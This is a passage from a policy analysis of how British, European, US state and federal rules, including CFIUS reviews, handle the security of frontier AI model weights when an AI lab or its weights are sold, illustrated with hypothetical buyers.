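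### What final orders require of buyers

In 2022 the British private equity firm Epiris bought Sepura, which makes communications devices for the emergency services. The UK Government's *Acquisition of Sepura Ltd by Epiris LLP notice of final order* required the parties to strengthen their protection of sensitive information and technology against unauthorised access, and to let government agencies into their premises to audit the measures. A similar order would work well for an American buyer of an AI lab.

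But foreign influence seems to have been the reason for the Sepura order. Hytera, a Chinese company, had owned Sepura since 2017, according to a Travers Smith briefing. Sepura (2024) attributed the order to its ownership before Epiris and said the government had revoked the order in June 2024, after the company returned to UK ownership. If officials had been worried about Epiris's own security, British ownership would have been a poor reason to drop the requirements. This is the company's account, and the government may have had other reasons.

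An order from April 2026 is closer to a test of security competence. It concerned Manx Telecom, the Isle of Man's main network operator and a supplier of services to the British government. The buyer, Dunlop Bidco, was a vehicle for the Jersey telecoms operator JT Group and CVC DIF, part of a global investment manager, according to ISPreview's *JT and CVC Get UK Gov Approval to Acquire Manx Telecom* (2026). Under the UK Government's *Acquisition of Manx Telecom Trading Limited by Dunlop Bidco Limited* (2026), Manx Telecom must maintain a cyber security group and appoint a senior executive to oversee it. The order gives the company's importance as a government supplier as the reason and doesn't mention a hostile state.

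Other orders are mainly about influence and continuity of supply:

- When Delin Ventures increased its stake in the chip designer Agile Analog, the government set rules for the make-up of the board and required security vetting for some directors. The company also has to warn the government before transferring assets or intellectual property to Delin, as the UK Government's *Acquisition of an additional 48.9% shareholding in Agile Analog Limited* (2025) records.
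- The UK Government's *Acquisition of Amiosec Limited by Pen10 Ltd* (2025) lists both the buyer and the target as British. Yet Menon (2025), in *Australia’s Pen10 gains security clearance to buy UK cyber-defense company*, described Pen10 as Australian and reported that the conditions protect Amiosec's supply of sensitive products to the government.
- In July 2026 the government restricted payments and communications between the parties when Willow Vision bought most of Future Technology Devices International. It feared that someone could use the company's past ownership to threaten critical infrastructure that relies on its products, according to the UK Government's *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2026).

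British officials clearly know how to impose security requirements, but in none of these five cases is the buyer's weak security the stated or reported reason for the order. Officials may have required loyal but careless buyers to improve their security without the public knowing. According to the UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), the government must publish a notice of each final order but has no duty to publish anything about a deal before then. A careless buyer might also have improved its security or withdrawn before a minister had to decide.

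The conditions help with one objection from the previous section, that a single check before closing can't deal with security that gets worse later. Manx Telecom has to keep its cyber security group after the sale, and Sepura had to admit auditors for as long as its order lasted. A one-off review can therefore create a continuing duty, but only for a company that has been sold, so Halden would have no such duty as long as nobody bought it.

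The year's only prohibition blocked a deal in which the buyers wanted a company's technology but not the company, much as Cask Street wants Halden's weights. Versarien, a British graphene firm, planned to transfer equipment, know-how and intellectual property to a joint venture with a Chinese company, Anhui Boundary Innovative Materials Technology. UKTN's *Government blocks takeover of Graphene company by Chinese buyer* (2025) described the transfer as a rescue of a struggling firm, and BusinessCloud reported that Versarien had appointed administrators the week before the government blocked the deal. The UK Government's order, *Acquisition of tangible and intangible assets held by Versarien Plc* (2025), took effect on 20 August 2025. Its stated purpose was to protect knowledge of graphene that could have military and civilian uses.

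The government later revoked the order because the joint venture was no longer going ahead (UK Government, *Acquisition of tangible and intangible assets held by Versarien Plc*, 2026). The case shows that British law can protect knowledge when a company is in financial trouble. But the buyer was Chinese and the concern was where the knowledge would go, so the case isn't evidence of a test that ignores nationality. CFIUS could probably have reviewed a comparable American deal.

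### Sweden and the Netherlands

Sweden's Protective Security Act covers sales to Swedish buyers as well as foreign ones. Since 2021, anyone who plans to sell operations that matter to Sweden's security must first assess what classified information the buyer could reach and whether the sale is suitable on protective security grounds. The seller must then consult a supervisory authority, which can demand protective measures or forbid the sale.

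The Swedish test is broad enough to cover a buyer that is loyal but can't keep secrets. After the sale, the Act's security duties apply to whoever runs the operations. The weakness is that the seller, who wants to be paid, makes the first assessment. A lab's founders with a generous offer from Ridgeway might not look closely at Ridgeway's servers, so the consultation matters. Another limit is that the rule would apply to an AI lab only if its work already counted as security-sensitive.

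The Dutch Vifo Act, in force since 2023, is closer to the British model. It requires the government to review takeovers of certain vital companies and companies with sensitive technology. Like the British law, it applies to domestic buyers, though reviews that cover every buyer can still focus mainly on foreign influence.

### The cost of reviewing everyone

The British figures are also relevant to the objection that a wider review would burden ordinary business. The law firm Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports that 98.9 percent of deals went ahead without intervention in 2025–26. That is consistent with the nine final orders and four withdrawals among the roughly 1,220 notified deals that officials reviewed.

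Most buyers have to wait. Officials took about 11 working days to accept a mandatory notification as complete, up from seven the year before, and then had up to 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for assessment. The assessment took another 47 calendar days on average for deals they cleared, and 97 for deals that ended in a final order.

These delays come from a system that covers 17 areas of the economy, and 58 percent of its notifications involve defence. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that Britain receives almost four times as many notifications as Germany. An American rule that covered only developers of advanced AI would create a tiny fraction of that work. The British experience is therefore strong evidence that the US government could handle reviews of domestic buyers of AI labs.

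The low rate of intervention is better evidence that review would be a light burden on most buyers than that it would do much good. If officials leave about 99 percent of deals alone, the review changes little about what most buyers do. The low rate could mean that most deals are harmless, or that officials miss some of the dangerous ones. We can't tell which from the statistics, because nobody counts the thefts that a condition prevented.

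Enforcement is also gentle. In 2025–26 the government identified 42 possible offences of completing a deal without the required approval, down from 60 the year before. It imposed no penalties and asked the companies for reassurance that they would not do it again. That may be sensible if the companies made honest mistakes and the deals were harmless, but the buyer of an AI lab could copy the weights to an insecure network before officials noticed the deal, and voiding the purchase afterwards would not secure the copies.

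Political abuse of the power to review domestic buyers is a more serious worry than delay. The NSI Act allows the minister to use the power only for national security, and requires him to take account of the published statement, which either House of Parliament can reject within 40 days. He can make a final order only if he considers its measures necessary and proportionate, and he must publish a notice of the order.

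These limits are mostly procedural. The Act doesn't define national security, and it provides that nothing in the statement limits the power to call in a deal. A minister who wanted to obstruct an opponent's purchase would have to give a security reason but would have wide discretion in choosing one.

An American rule for AI labs could leave officials less discretion. It could require a domestic buyer to have specific protections, such as keeping weights off personal devices, instead of letting officials judge whether the buyer threatens national security. A president who wanted to block the purchase would then have to identify a missing protection, and a court could check whether it was missing. This would work best for basic measures. Experts disagree about what SL4 and SL5 require, so a rule based on those levels would give officials back much of their discretion.

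### Which AI companies the British rule will cover

The duty to notify in Britain depends on what the target company does, so the definition of an AI company determines how many deals the rule covers. In March 2026 the government said it would narrow the definition to companies that create or modify AI systems and exclude most that only use them. Katten described the change as an exemption for certain "off-the-shelf" AI products. When the annual report appeared in July, neither this change nor a planned exemption for the officials who take charge of insolvent companies had become law.

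The narrower definition makes sense for most businesses. A shop that uses a chatbot to answer customers has no secrets a spy would want, so a notification about its sale wastes time. Halden would remain covered because it creates its own model, and so would a company that modified Halden's model for its own purposes.

The AI category could miss a company that only runs a powerful model on its own machines. Suppose Halden licensed its model to a British bank and installed a copy in the bank's data centre. Depending on the final wording, the bank might count as a user, in which case anyone who bought the bank would have no duty under that category to notify the government. Yet the bank would hold a complete copy of the weights, which a thief could use as easily as a copy stolen from Halden.

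Other changes would partly make up for this. Mitchell and colleagues reported that the government also plans to extend the data infrastructure category to third-party-operated data centres and some cloud and managed service providers. That would cover sales of some places where labs keep their weights. The bank's own data centre might still fall outside both categories. The minister could call in the bank's sale anyway, but only if officials knew the weights were there.

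## The case for security duties on whoever holds the weights

A thief could steal the weights of Halden's model from the British bank that has a copy. A government that reviews only sales might never check how the bank protects that copy, because the bank never bought an AI lab and may never be sold itself. Some people would therefore regulate possession instead of sales. Anyone with the closed weights of a sufficiently dangerous model, however they obtained them, would have to protect them to a set standard until they deleted their last copy.

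Under such a rule, a sale would transfer the duty to the buyer unchanged. If Halden had to meet SL3, any buyer, whether Ridgeway or Laurentide, would have to meet it from its first day as owner. Officials would not need to know which country the buyer came from.

Most proposals for AI security law concern developers and say little about later owners. *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan to approve advanced models much as the United States certifies aircraft, would have a regulator verify a developer's security before training starts and set further security requirements once the model is deployed. It recommends regulating from early development until after deployment, partly because of the risk of theft. A security rule for whoever holds the weights extends that reasoning to anyone who acquires a model that someone else trained.

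### Security after the sale closes

Officials can set lasting conditions when a company is sold, as Britain did for Manx Telecom and as CFIUS can in a mitigation agreement, but security often gets worse for reasons unrelated to a sale. Experienced engineers leave, researchers ask for exceptions so that they can work faster, and the board cuts the budget after a bad year.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose thieves have a 2 percent chance of stealing Halden's weights in the first year after a sale. If the yearly chance stays the same, the chance of a theft within five years is

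1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10 percent.

If neglect doubles the yearly chance every year, the result is

1 − (0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84 × 0.68) ≈ 51 percent.

An inspector on closing day would find the same security in both cases.

The risk can also rise while the owner changes nothing, because attackers improve. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which the best public AI models went within eighteen months from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. In a British and American assessment from July 2026, the strongest closed models, running without their usual safeguards, finished a different simulated attack six or seven times out of ten. The simulated networks were weakly defended, so the results are little evidence of how an attack on an SL3 lab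 would go. They are more worrying for a company like Ridgeway, whose network is secured to SL1.

Fining an owner after a theft does not bring the weights back. To work from the first day, a standing duty would also have to forbid transferring weights to anyone who hasn't yet shown that they can protect them. That would bring back a check at the time of sale, though a narrower one than the British check, since it concerns only security. It would also cover a licensed copy like the bank's, which changes hands without anyone buying a company.

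### New owners under three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on developers of advanced AI that mention the security of model weights. To see whom these laws bind, suppose that Halden operates in all three states, spent more than $100 million on computing and trained its model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in all three laws. Halden had revenue of $100 million last year, Ridgeway $4 billion and Laurentide $200 million. Cask Street has set up a new company to hold Halden's assets, and that company has no revenue and no sizable sister companies.

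California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A *large* frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights".

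Cask Street has not trained any models, so owning the weights does not make it a frontier developer, and SB 53 imposes no duties on it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reads the law's scope the same way. Cask Street's position would be less clear if it trained the model further. The threshold counts the original training together with later changes, but the definition of a developer refers to computing power that the person has used or intends to use, so Cask Street could argue that it had used only a tiny fraction of the total.

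The Ridgeway case comes out better than the definition might suggest. Ridgeway buys the whole company, so Halden still exists and is still the person who trained the model. Because a parent is an affiliate, Ridgeway's revenue now counts towards Halden's total, and Halden must publish a framework, which it may never have had to do before. However, the duty belongs to Halden, while the risky copy would be on Ridgeway's network. A prosecutor could argue that Halden's framework must cover that copy too. If Ridgeway moved the model into another subsidiary and closed Halden down, that argument would depend on whether a successor counts as having "trained" the model. A rule based on possession would avoid that question.

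Laurentide and Halden have combined revenue of $300 million, so Halden does not become a large developer. It must publish a short report when it releases a new model, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe, so Halden might not have to report one that happened under Laurentide's ownership.

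The California Legislature's text sets no minimum level of security, even for large developers. A large developer must describe its practices and follow them, so it could comply with weak practices that it described honestly. A committee of the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch". The word "unreleased" is also ambiguous. It could mean weights that nobody has published, which would include Halden's, or the weights of models that the company hasn't launched yet. On the second reading, the framework could leave out a model as soon as customers started using it.

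New York passed a rule for new owners and then removed it. The rule was in the version of the state's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025. Under that text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model and kept none, "the receiving person shall be considered the large developer" and would take over the legal duties. This clause would have fitted Cask Street well.

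Other parts of that text would also have helped. It counted a company's internal use of a model as deployment, so a buyer that wanted the model only for its own business would first have needed a security protocol, including protection against sophisticated attackers. It also required the theft of weights to be reported within 72 hours if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. But the clause on transfers had gaps. If Halden had kept even a licence to use the model, the buyer would have avoided the duties. The clause also covered rights rather than copies, so it would not have applied to the bank.

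In March 2026, the governor signed the changes she had negotiated with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaced the earlier article with one that closely follows California's. It defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model, limits the definition of deployment to making the model available to others, and contains no clause on transferred models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendment also introduced the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A possible fine of $1 million would hardly change Ridgeway's decision, in the earlier example, about whether to spend $40 million on better security.

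The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement and renew it "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred". The statement lists the company's name, offices, contacts and, if it is privately held, everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more, but includes nothing about security. It is also unclear who would renew the statement after a sale to Cask Street, since Halden would no longer have the model and Cask Street would not be a large frontier developer.

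Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that the governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor reports on the company's internal controls and has access to unredacted documents.

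The audit requirement would not apply to a small buyer. The Illinois General Assembly defined a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. That definition excludes Cask Street, and the revenue threshold excludes Halden under Laurentide. Halden under Ridgeway would face an audit, though possibly months after the sale. The auditor would compare Halden's conduct with the statute and Halden's own framework, neither of which sets a security level such as SL3.

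| Law | Ridgeway buys the company | Cask Street buys the weights | Laurentide buys the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Halden owes a framework | No duty | Halden owes basic reports |
| RAISE Act as first signed | Halden owes a security protocol | Cask Street owes one, if Halden keeps no rights | Halden owes a security protocol |
| RAISE Act as amended | Halden owes a framework | No duty | Halden owes basic reports |
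| SB 315 (Illinois), from 2028 | Halden owes a framework and yearly audits | No duty | Halden owes basic reports |

Lawmakers chose a revenue threshold to spare small companies, but the California Legislature conceded that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. The threshold is especially poorly suited to protecting weights, because a stolen copy does the same damage however much its owner earned. It is also based on revenue in the previous calendar year, so a lab that is losing customers can drop out of the "large" category while it still holds all its weights.

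### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a real security standard. Since August 2025 it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold, and the Act has no revenue test. If Halden offered its model in Europe, it would have this duty whether its owner was Laurentide or Ridgeway.

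The Act, however, defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and also places it on the European market under its own name or trademark. Cask Street would do neither if it bought the weights and stored them on a server in Frankfurt, so on its plain wording the Act would not bind it.

Ridgeway's case is harder. Suppose Halden had European customers and Ridgeway ended the service but kept the model for its own business. The Act's preamble exempts some models that companies use only internally, but says the relevant duties should always apply to the most capable models. A regulator could rely on that passage to hold Halden to its duties after the service closed. The passage would be much less useful against a buyer that had never been a provider.

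The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025. Companies that sign its security chapter promise to protect a covered model until they publish its weights or securely delete them, which is very nearly a duty that lasts as long as they hold the weights. The promise doesn't bind a buyer that hasn't signed.

### Federal reporting duties and export controls

The US government once required companies developing very large models to report "the ownership and possession of the model weights" and the physical and digital measures protecting them. This requirement came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies had to report on an ongoing basis, so officials could have noticed when a lab's security got worse.

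The order only required companies to report and set no level of protection. Like the state laws, it applied to companies that developed models or intended to. *Certified Safe* noted in 2024 that no model yet exceeded the order's computing threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. He also told officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced models, according to Klare (2026) in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

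In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic needed a licence to provide them to any foreign person, including foreign nationals inside the United States. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the department was reacting to reports that people could override Fable 5's safeguards and use it to create cybersecurity threats, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some vetted users, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

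The test in this episode was the user's nationality. Neither HSF Kramer nor Woodward and Rogoyski describe any standard in the directive for protecting weights. If the same controls had covered Halden's model, Laurentide would have needed a licence to receive it no matter how good Laurentide's security was, while Ridgeway could have moved the weights to its SL1 network without a licence as long as it gave access only to Americans.

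Earlier that month the president had issued an order setting up a voluntary review, lasting up to 30 days, of new models before their release. That review might find dangerous abilities in Halden's next model, but it would not examine a buyer that never released anything.

### Reactors, classified contracts and banks

American regulators already test a new owner's competence in other dangerous or sensitive businesses, such as nuclear power stations, defence contractors and banks. In all three, they combine the test with continuing supervision, though the timing of the test differs.

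**Nuclear licences.** The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids anyone to transfer a nuclear licence, directly or indirectly, without the written consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This applies to involuntary transfers and to changes in control of the company that holds the licence. A buyer must give the commission the same kind of information about its technical and financial qualifications as a first-time applicant. The commission consents only if it finds the buyer "qualified to be the holder of the license" and the transfer otherwise lawful. Its inspectors continue to check the plant after the transfer.

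A similar rule for weights would treat the hypothetical buyers very differently than CFIUS would. Ridgeway could qualify by leaving the model on Halden's servers and keeping Halden's security team. Laurentide would first have to improve its systems in Montreal, and Cask Street would fail because it has no security staff. Nuclear law also has a nationality test, which restricts foreign ownership of reactors, although Congress relaxed it for many allied owners in 2024.

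A contractor needs a facility clearance before it can work with the US government's classified information. Officials examine whether the company needs access, whether it has a record of honest conduct, whether its key managers can obtain personal clearances and whether foreign owners have too much influence. They decide separately whether the company may store classified material on its own premises. A loyal company without adequate storage can therefore have a clearance and still have to work at someone else's site. Critics of nationality-based screening would like loyalty and competence to be judged separately for model weights too.

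The clearance system cannot stop a sale between two American companies. A contractor must report a change of ownership, and the government can then suspend its clearance. This works because the contractor would lose its contracts and the secrets belong to the government, which can ask for them back. Ridgeway would own Halden's weights and might have no government contracts to lose, so an AI rule would need its own penalty.

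Under the Change in Bank Control Act of 1978, anyone, American or foreign, who wants control of an insured bank must give its federal regulator 60 days' notice. The regulator can reject a buyer whose finances might endanger the bank. It can also reject one if the "competence, experience, or integrity" of the buyer or its proposed managers would make the purchase against the interests of depositors or the public. Examiners then visit the bank regularly, whoever owns it.

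Banking law has the best answer to the fear that a president could use a wider review to choose friendly owners. A bank regulator that rejects a buyer must explain why in writing, and the buyer can ask for a hearing and then go to court. Judges still defer a good deal to regulators, but the regulator must defend a finding about the buyer's fitness, which is harder to invent than a vague threat to national security.

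All three systems show that governments can routinely question the competence of domestic buyers without bringing sales to a halt. The comparison with AI labs has limits, though. A thief can copy weights but not a reactor, and weights are easier to steal unnoticed than a reactor or a bank. Bank regulators also have an insurance fund to protect and a century of experience with failing banks, while officials have much less practice in judging who can guard weights.

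### Weights that the owner cannot copy

Engineers may be able to reduce the risk from a careless owner by keeping the weights inside hardware that never releases them. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders in industry, government and civil society and ranked areas of security work by importance. Confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it, came fourth, and a tamper-proof module built for model weights came eighth.

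Confidential computing works roughly as follows:

1. The lab stores the weights only in encrypted form.
2. A special area of the chip records exactly which software it has loaded and signs that record with a key built into the hardware.
3. A separate key service checks the signature and the software. If both are in order, it sends the decryption key to that chip.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in the protected area and lets out only the model's answers.

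This stops an intruder on the surrounding network from simply copying the file, but an owner who controls the key service can still approve a program that writes the weights to an ordinary disk. The designers could restrain even a hostile owner by splitting control of the keys, so that any new software or move to other hardware needs the agreement of an independent custodian. Ridgeway could then buy Halden, use the model and collect the income, but could not put the weights on its own network without the custodian's consent.

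Several hard problems would have to be solved for this to work. Halden would need to find and delete every unprotected copy made before the hardware arrived. Its researchers constantly change weights during training, so they would need a way to work inside the protected area. An owner could also ask the model millions of questions and train an imitation on the answers. Physical attacks may be the hardest to prevent, since an owner who keeps the machine in its own building has unlimited time to take it apart. Gekker and colleagues list the weight module as something for engineers to design and build, so a law passed today could not require labs to buy one.

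### Inspectors, standards and money

Someone has to check that holders meet their security duties. There are few advanced labs, but a rule on possession would also cover banks, cloud companies and anyone else with a licensed copy, and no public register lists them. The obvious start would be a duty to report possession like the one in Executive Order 14110, extended beyond developers. Honest companies would register their copies, but inspectors would have trouble finding those that companies had forgotten or wanted to hide.

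Illinois leaves the checking to private auditors, whom the developer pays. To keep them independent, the Illinois General Assembly barred other financial ties between auditor and developer, and any payment that depends on the result. But the auditor still has a reason to please the developer, which can hire someone else next year. Auditors also lack an agreed method. Gekker and colleagues rank protocols for auditing AI companies among the work still to be done. Three of the paper's authors, including the lead, work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits. They disclosed this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias, but the interest could still have affected how high the paper ranks auditing.

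The lack of settled standards is a more serious objection to strict duties than to basic ones. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, so lawmakers could require those measures now, beginning with the ban on personal devices. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, which suggests that even a low minimum would help against ordinary criminals, though it would do little against a capable state. A law that required SL5 before anyone could achieve it would in effect ban holding the weights, and one that listed particular measures could go out of date within a year or two. Lawmakers could reduce that second problem by fixing the basic measures in the statute and letting an agency update the rest, though this would give the agency more discretion.

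A failing lab's hardest problem is money. A fine is little deterrent to a company that can't pay its staff, and its security team may leave while it still holds the weights. Nuclear regulation deals with a similar problem by making plant owners set aside money for dismantling the plant while they can still afford to. A lab could do the same on a smaller scale. If protecting Halden's weights costs $2 million a month and an orderly sale or deletion takes six months, Halden would deposit $12 million with a third party while its business was healthy.

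Unlike a reactor, weights can be deleted at almost no cost. Lenders would probably object, since the weights may be the company's most valuable remaining asset. They might also object to a strict transfer rule. If every bidder had to show adequate security and fund its own deposit, Cask Street would have to find a partner or drop out, and creditors could expect a lower price with fewer bidders.

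## How far US review already examines a buyer's security

CFIUS cannot review Ridgeway's purchase, so critics are right that American screening ignores weak security in that case. They are only partly right about Laurentide, because when a foreign company wants to buy a US lab, CFIUS can examine how both companies protect their technology and can make better security a condition of the sale. But it has no set security standard for buyers, and a buyer that is friendly but careless does not clearly fit its definition of risk.

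### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

CFIUS can't impose conditions on a deal, or send it to the President, without first analysing the risk on the basis of credible evidence. On its website, CFIUS lists the three parts of that analysis, as its regulations define them:

- the threat, which is a function of the foreign person's intent and capability to act in a way that impairs national security;
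- the vulnerability, which is how far the nature of the US business leaves national security open to harm;
- the consequence, which is the harm that could reasonably follow if the threat actor exploited the vulnerability.

Read literally, these definitions don't cover Laurentide. Its managers don't intend to harm the United States, so they pose no threat, and without a threat actor nobody would exploit a vulnerability. Laurentide's weak network also falls outside the definition of vulnerability, which concerns the business for sale. That business, Halden, protects its weights at SL3.

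CFIUS staff use a broader framework. They have published a matrix of eight common categories of risk, with notes on what counts as threat, vulnerability and consequence in each. The category closest to the theft of model weights is technology transfer, and the table below applies the notes on that category to Laurentide's purchase.

| Part of the analysis | What staff look for | Laurentide's purchase of Halden |
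|---|---|---|
| Threat | Intent and capability to allow unauthorised transfer of sensitive technology, or actions that could result in it | No intent, but Laurentide would move the weights to an SL1 network |
| Vulnerability | The US business owns or develops sensitive technology or know-how | Halden has the weights of an advanced model |
| Consequence | Foreign threat actors could obtain or use the technology | Hackers working for a hostile state could run the model |
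| Purpose of any conditions | To prevent unauthorised transfer, "whether intentional or unintentional" | To keep the weights somewhere safer than Montreal |

The second half of the threat entry covers a careless buyer, since putting valuable files on a badly protected network is an action that could result in their transfer. The matrix has similar wording for cybersecurity, where staff also count it as a vulnerability if the US business itself "lacks robust safeguards". A careless lab therefore fits the analysis more easily than a careless buyer of a careful lab.

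The matrix has little legal weight. Staff published it for information and said explicitly that it was not a policy or a commitment, whereas the regulations define threat as intent and capability. A lawyer for Laurentide could therefore argue that a company with no hostile intent isn't a threat. She would probably lose, because courts defer heavily to the government on national security. Most buyers would never make this argument, because they want the deal to close and will accept reasonable conditions.

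CFIUS must also look for a risk that arises from the transaction. Laurentide's purchase would clearly create one by lowering Halden's protection from SL3 to SL1. If Halden were already at SL1 and Laurentide changed nothing, it would be harder to attribute the risk to the sale, although the weights would be just as easy to steal.

CFIUS can also act only where other laws fall short. That is easy to show at present because no federal law sets a minimum level of security for weights. If Congress imposed a standing duty like the one described in the previous section, CFIUS would have less reason to write its own security terms for foreign buyers.

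### Executive Order 14083 and the cybersecurity plan

In September 2022 President Biden signed Executive Order 14083, which told CFIUS to pay attention to several risks that the law's list of factors did not spell out, including cybersecurity. According to the White House's *President Biden Signs Executive Order to Ensure Robust Reviews* (2022), the committee is to consider whether a deal could enable malicious cyber activity by a foreign buyer or others connected to it. It must also look at the cyber defences, practices and capabilities of "all parties to the transaction" as part of that assessment. CFIUS still lists the order among the presidential directions that guide its reviews, alongside President Trump's America First Investment Policy.

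"All parties" includes the buyer, so the order contradicts the claim that CFIUS may look only at a buyer's loyalty. But President Biden may not have had careless buyers in mind. The same passage begins with investors who have the "capability and intent" to conduct cyber intrusions, and it treats poor security as something that could help them. On that reading, officials would ask whether Halden's defences could keep a hostile parent company out of its systems. On a wider reading, they would also ask whether Laurentide's defences could keep out an unrelated foreign hacker. The wording allows both readings, so an official worried about Laurentide's network could rely on the wider one.

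The regulations also require companies filing a full notice to describe any cybersecurity plan that will protect the US business's networks, systems, data storage and facilities from attack, and to include a copy. Laurentide would therefore have to tell CFIUS how it meant to protect Halden after the purchase, though critics think nobody asks buyers about this.

This duty has gaps. A business without a plan can say so and still file a valid notice. The plan concerns the US business's systems, so it might not cover a copy of the weights on Laurentide's servers in Canada. CFIUS could ask about those servers, and it can reject a notice if the parties don't answer its follow-up questions, but officials would have to think to ask. Parties can also file a declaration instead, a shorter form that CFIUS has only 30 days to assess. In 2025 the committee cleared 92 of 140 declarations without requiring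 a longer filing.

CFIUS's questions about a buyer's security are useful only if its staff understand the answers. In 2025 the Treasury set up an Office of Research and Analysis, staffed by scientists, engineers and data specialists, to help investigate foreign investments. CFIUS hasn't said how many of those staff know how to protect a large AI model.

### What a mitigation agreement can require

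If CFIUS finds a risk that it thinks it can manage, it negotiates a mitigation agreement with the companies or imposes conditions. The terms must be likely to work, and officials must be able to check and enforce them. Several of the terms that CFIUS used in 2025 would suit an AI lab:

- only authorised people may reach certain technology, systems or facilities;
- the US business keeps its computer network separate;
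- particular equipment and operations stay in the United States;
- the company tells the government before it moves stored data, and waits to hear whether the government objects;
- the government approves the company's security officer;
- independent auditors check the company's compliance.

An agreement for Halden could use nearly all of these. The weights would stay on Halden's SL3 servers, cut off from Laurentide's network. Laurentide's managers could receive the model's answers and the profits but would have no accounts on the machines that store the weights. A security officer trusted by the government would decide who had accounts. CFIUS staff also suggest security plans that need the committee's approval, checks on outside suppliers and periodic reviews of source code. None of these measures refers to RAND's levels, but an agreement could require everything that makes up SL3 without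 naming it.

CFIUS wrote most of these terms to keep a foreign owner away from sensitive work. They also protect against a careless owner, because a separate network stops an intruder who has broken into the parent company from moving on to the lab. They do less about weaknesses inside the lab. If Laurentide halved Halden's security budget, the network would stay separate but fewer people would monitor it. To prevent that, the agreement would need to set a minimum number of security staff or list the measures required.

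At least one federal agency monitors each agreement, and since 2019 the Treasury and another agency have done so together. The agencies start with a meeting to explain the terms, then rely on regular reports from the company, staff training, outside audits and the right to inspect. On site visits they interview executives and ordinary employees, examine records and test the controls on who can enter rooms and log in to systems. If a company breaks the terms, CFIUS can fine it or reopen the review of the deal.

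This is much more than any state law on AI developers would require of Laurentide. If officials did their work well, Halden's weights would be better protected under Laurentide, a foreign owner, than under Ridgeway, which CFIUS can't ask to sign anything.

### Twenty-five notices or fifteen

In 2025, CFIUS used these powers to apply measures or conditions to 25 of the year's 207 notices, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Those 25 include the 15 notices that CFIUS cleared after a mitigation agreement, as counted in a law-firm article in the National Law Review. Both figures come from the committee's annual report.

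| What happened to the notice | Number |
|---|---|
| CFIUS cleared the deal after a mitigation agreement or order | 15 |
| The parties abandoned the deal and signed an agreement about the remaining risk | 2 |
| The parties abandoned the deal on conditions in a letter from the Treasury | 5 |
| CFIUS imposed temporary measures during its review | 2 |
| CFIUS and the parties agreed on temporary measures during its review | 1 |
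| Total | 25 |

CFIUS doesn't print this sum. The categories add up to 25 only without the year's two presidential orders, which CFIUS lists alongside them, so it probably excluded the orders from its count. The total also leaves out one agreement on a deal filed in 2024, almost certainly U.S. Steel, which a president prohibited before the committee reviewed it again.

The 15 agreements are more relevant to a dispute about careless owners, because in those cases a foreign buyer took over or invested in a US business and accepted continuing terms. The other ten cover deals that collapsed or were still under review. CFIUS doesn't publish how many of the 15 agreements dealt with cybersecurity, or whether any concerned an AI company.

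Conditions can also work by deterring buyers. In seven cases in 2025, the parties abandoned their deal because CFIUS either couldn't find terms that would resolve the risk or proposed terms that the parties wouldn't accept. These buyers may have included careless ones that didn't want to pay for better security and ones with hostile owners, but the figures don't separate the two.

### Fewer agreements and fewer visits

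The 2025 report suggests that CFIUS uses agreements less than it did a few years ago. The table below draws on the report and summaries by law firms. Most of the 2023 figures are from Mondaq, which compared the two annual reports. The number of deals subject to measures in 2024 is from Fenwick's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report Key Statistics and Trends*, and the shares of notices cleared with an agreement are from the National Law Review.

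| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | 233 | 209 | 207 |
| Deals with measures or conditions | 43 | 25 | 25 |
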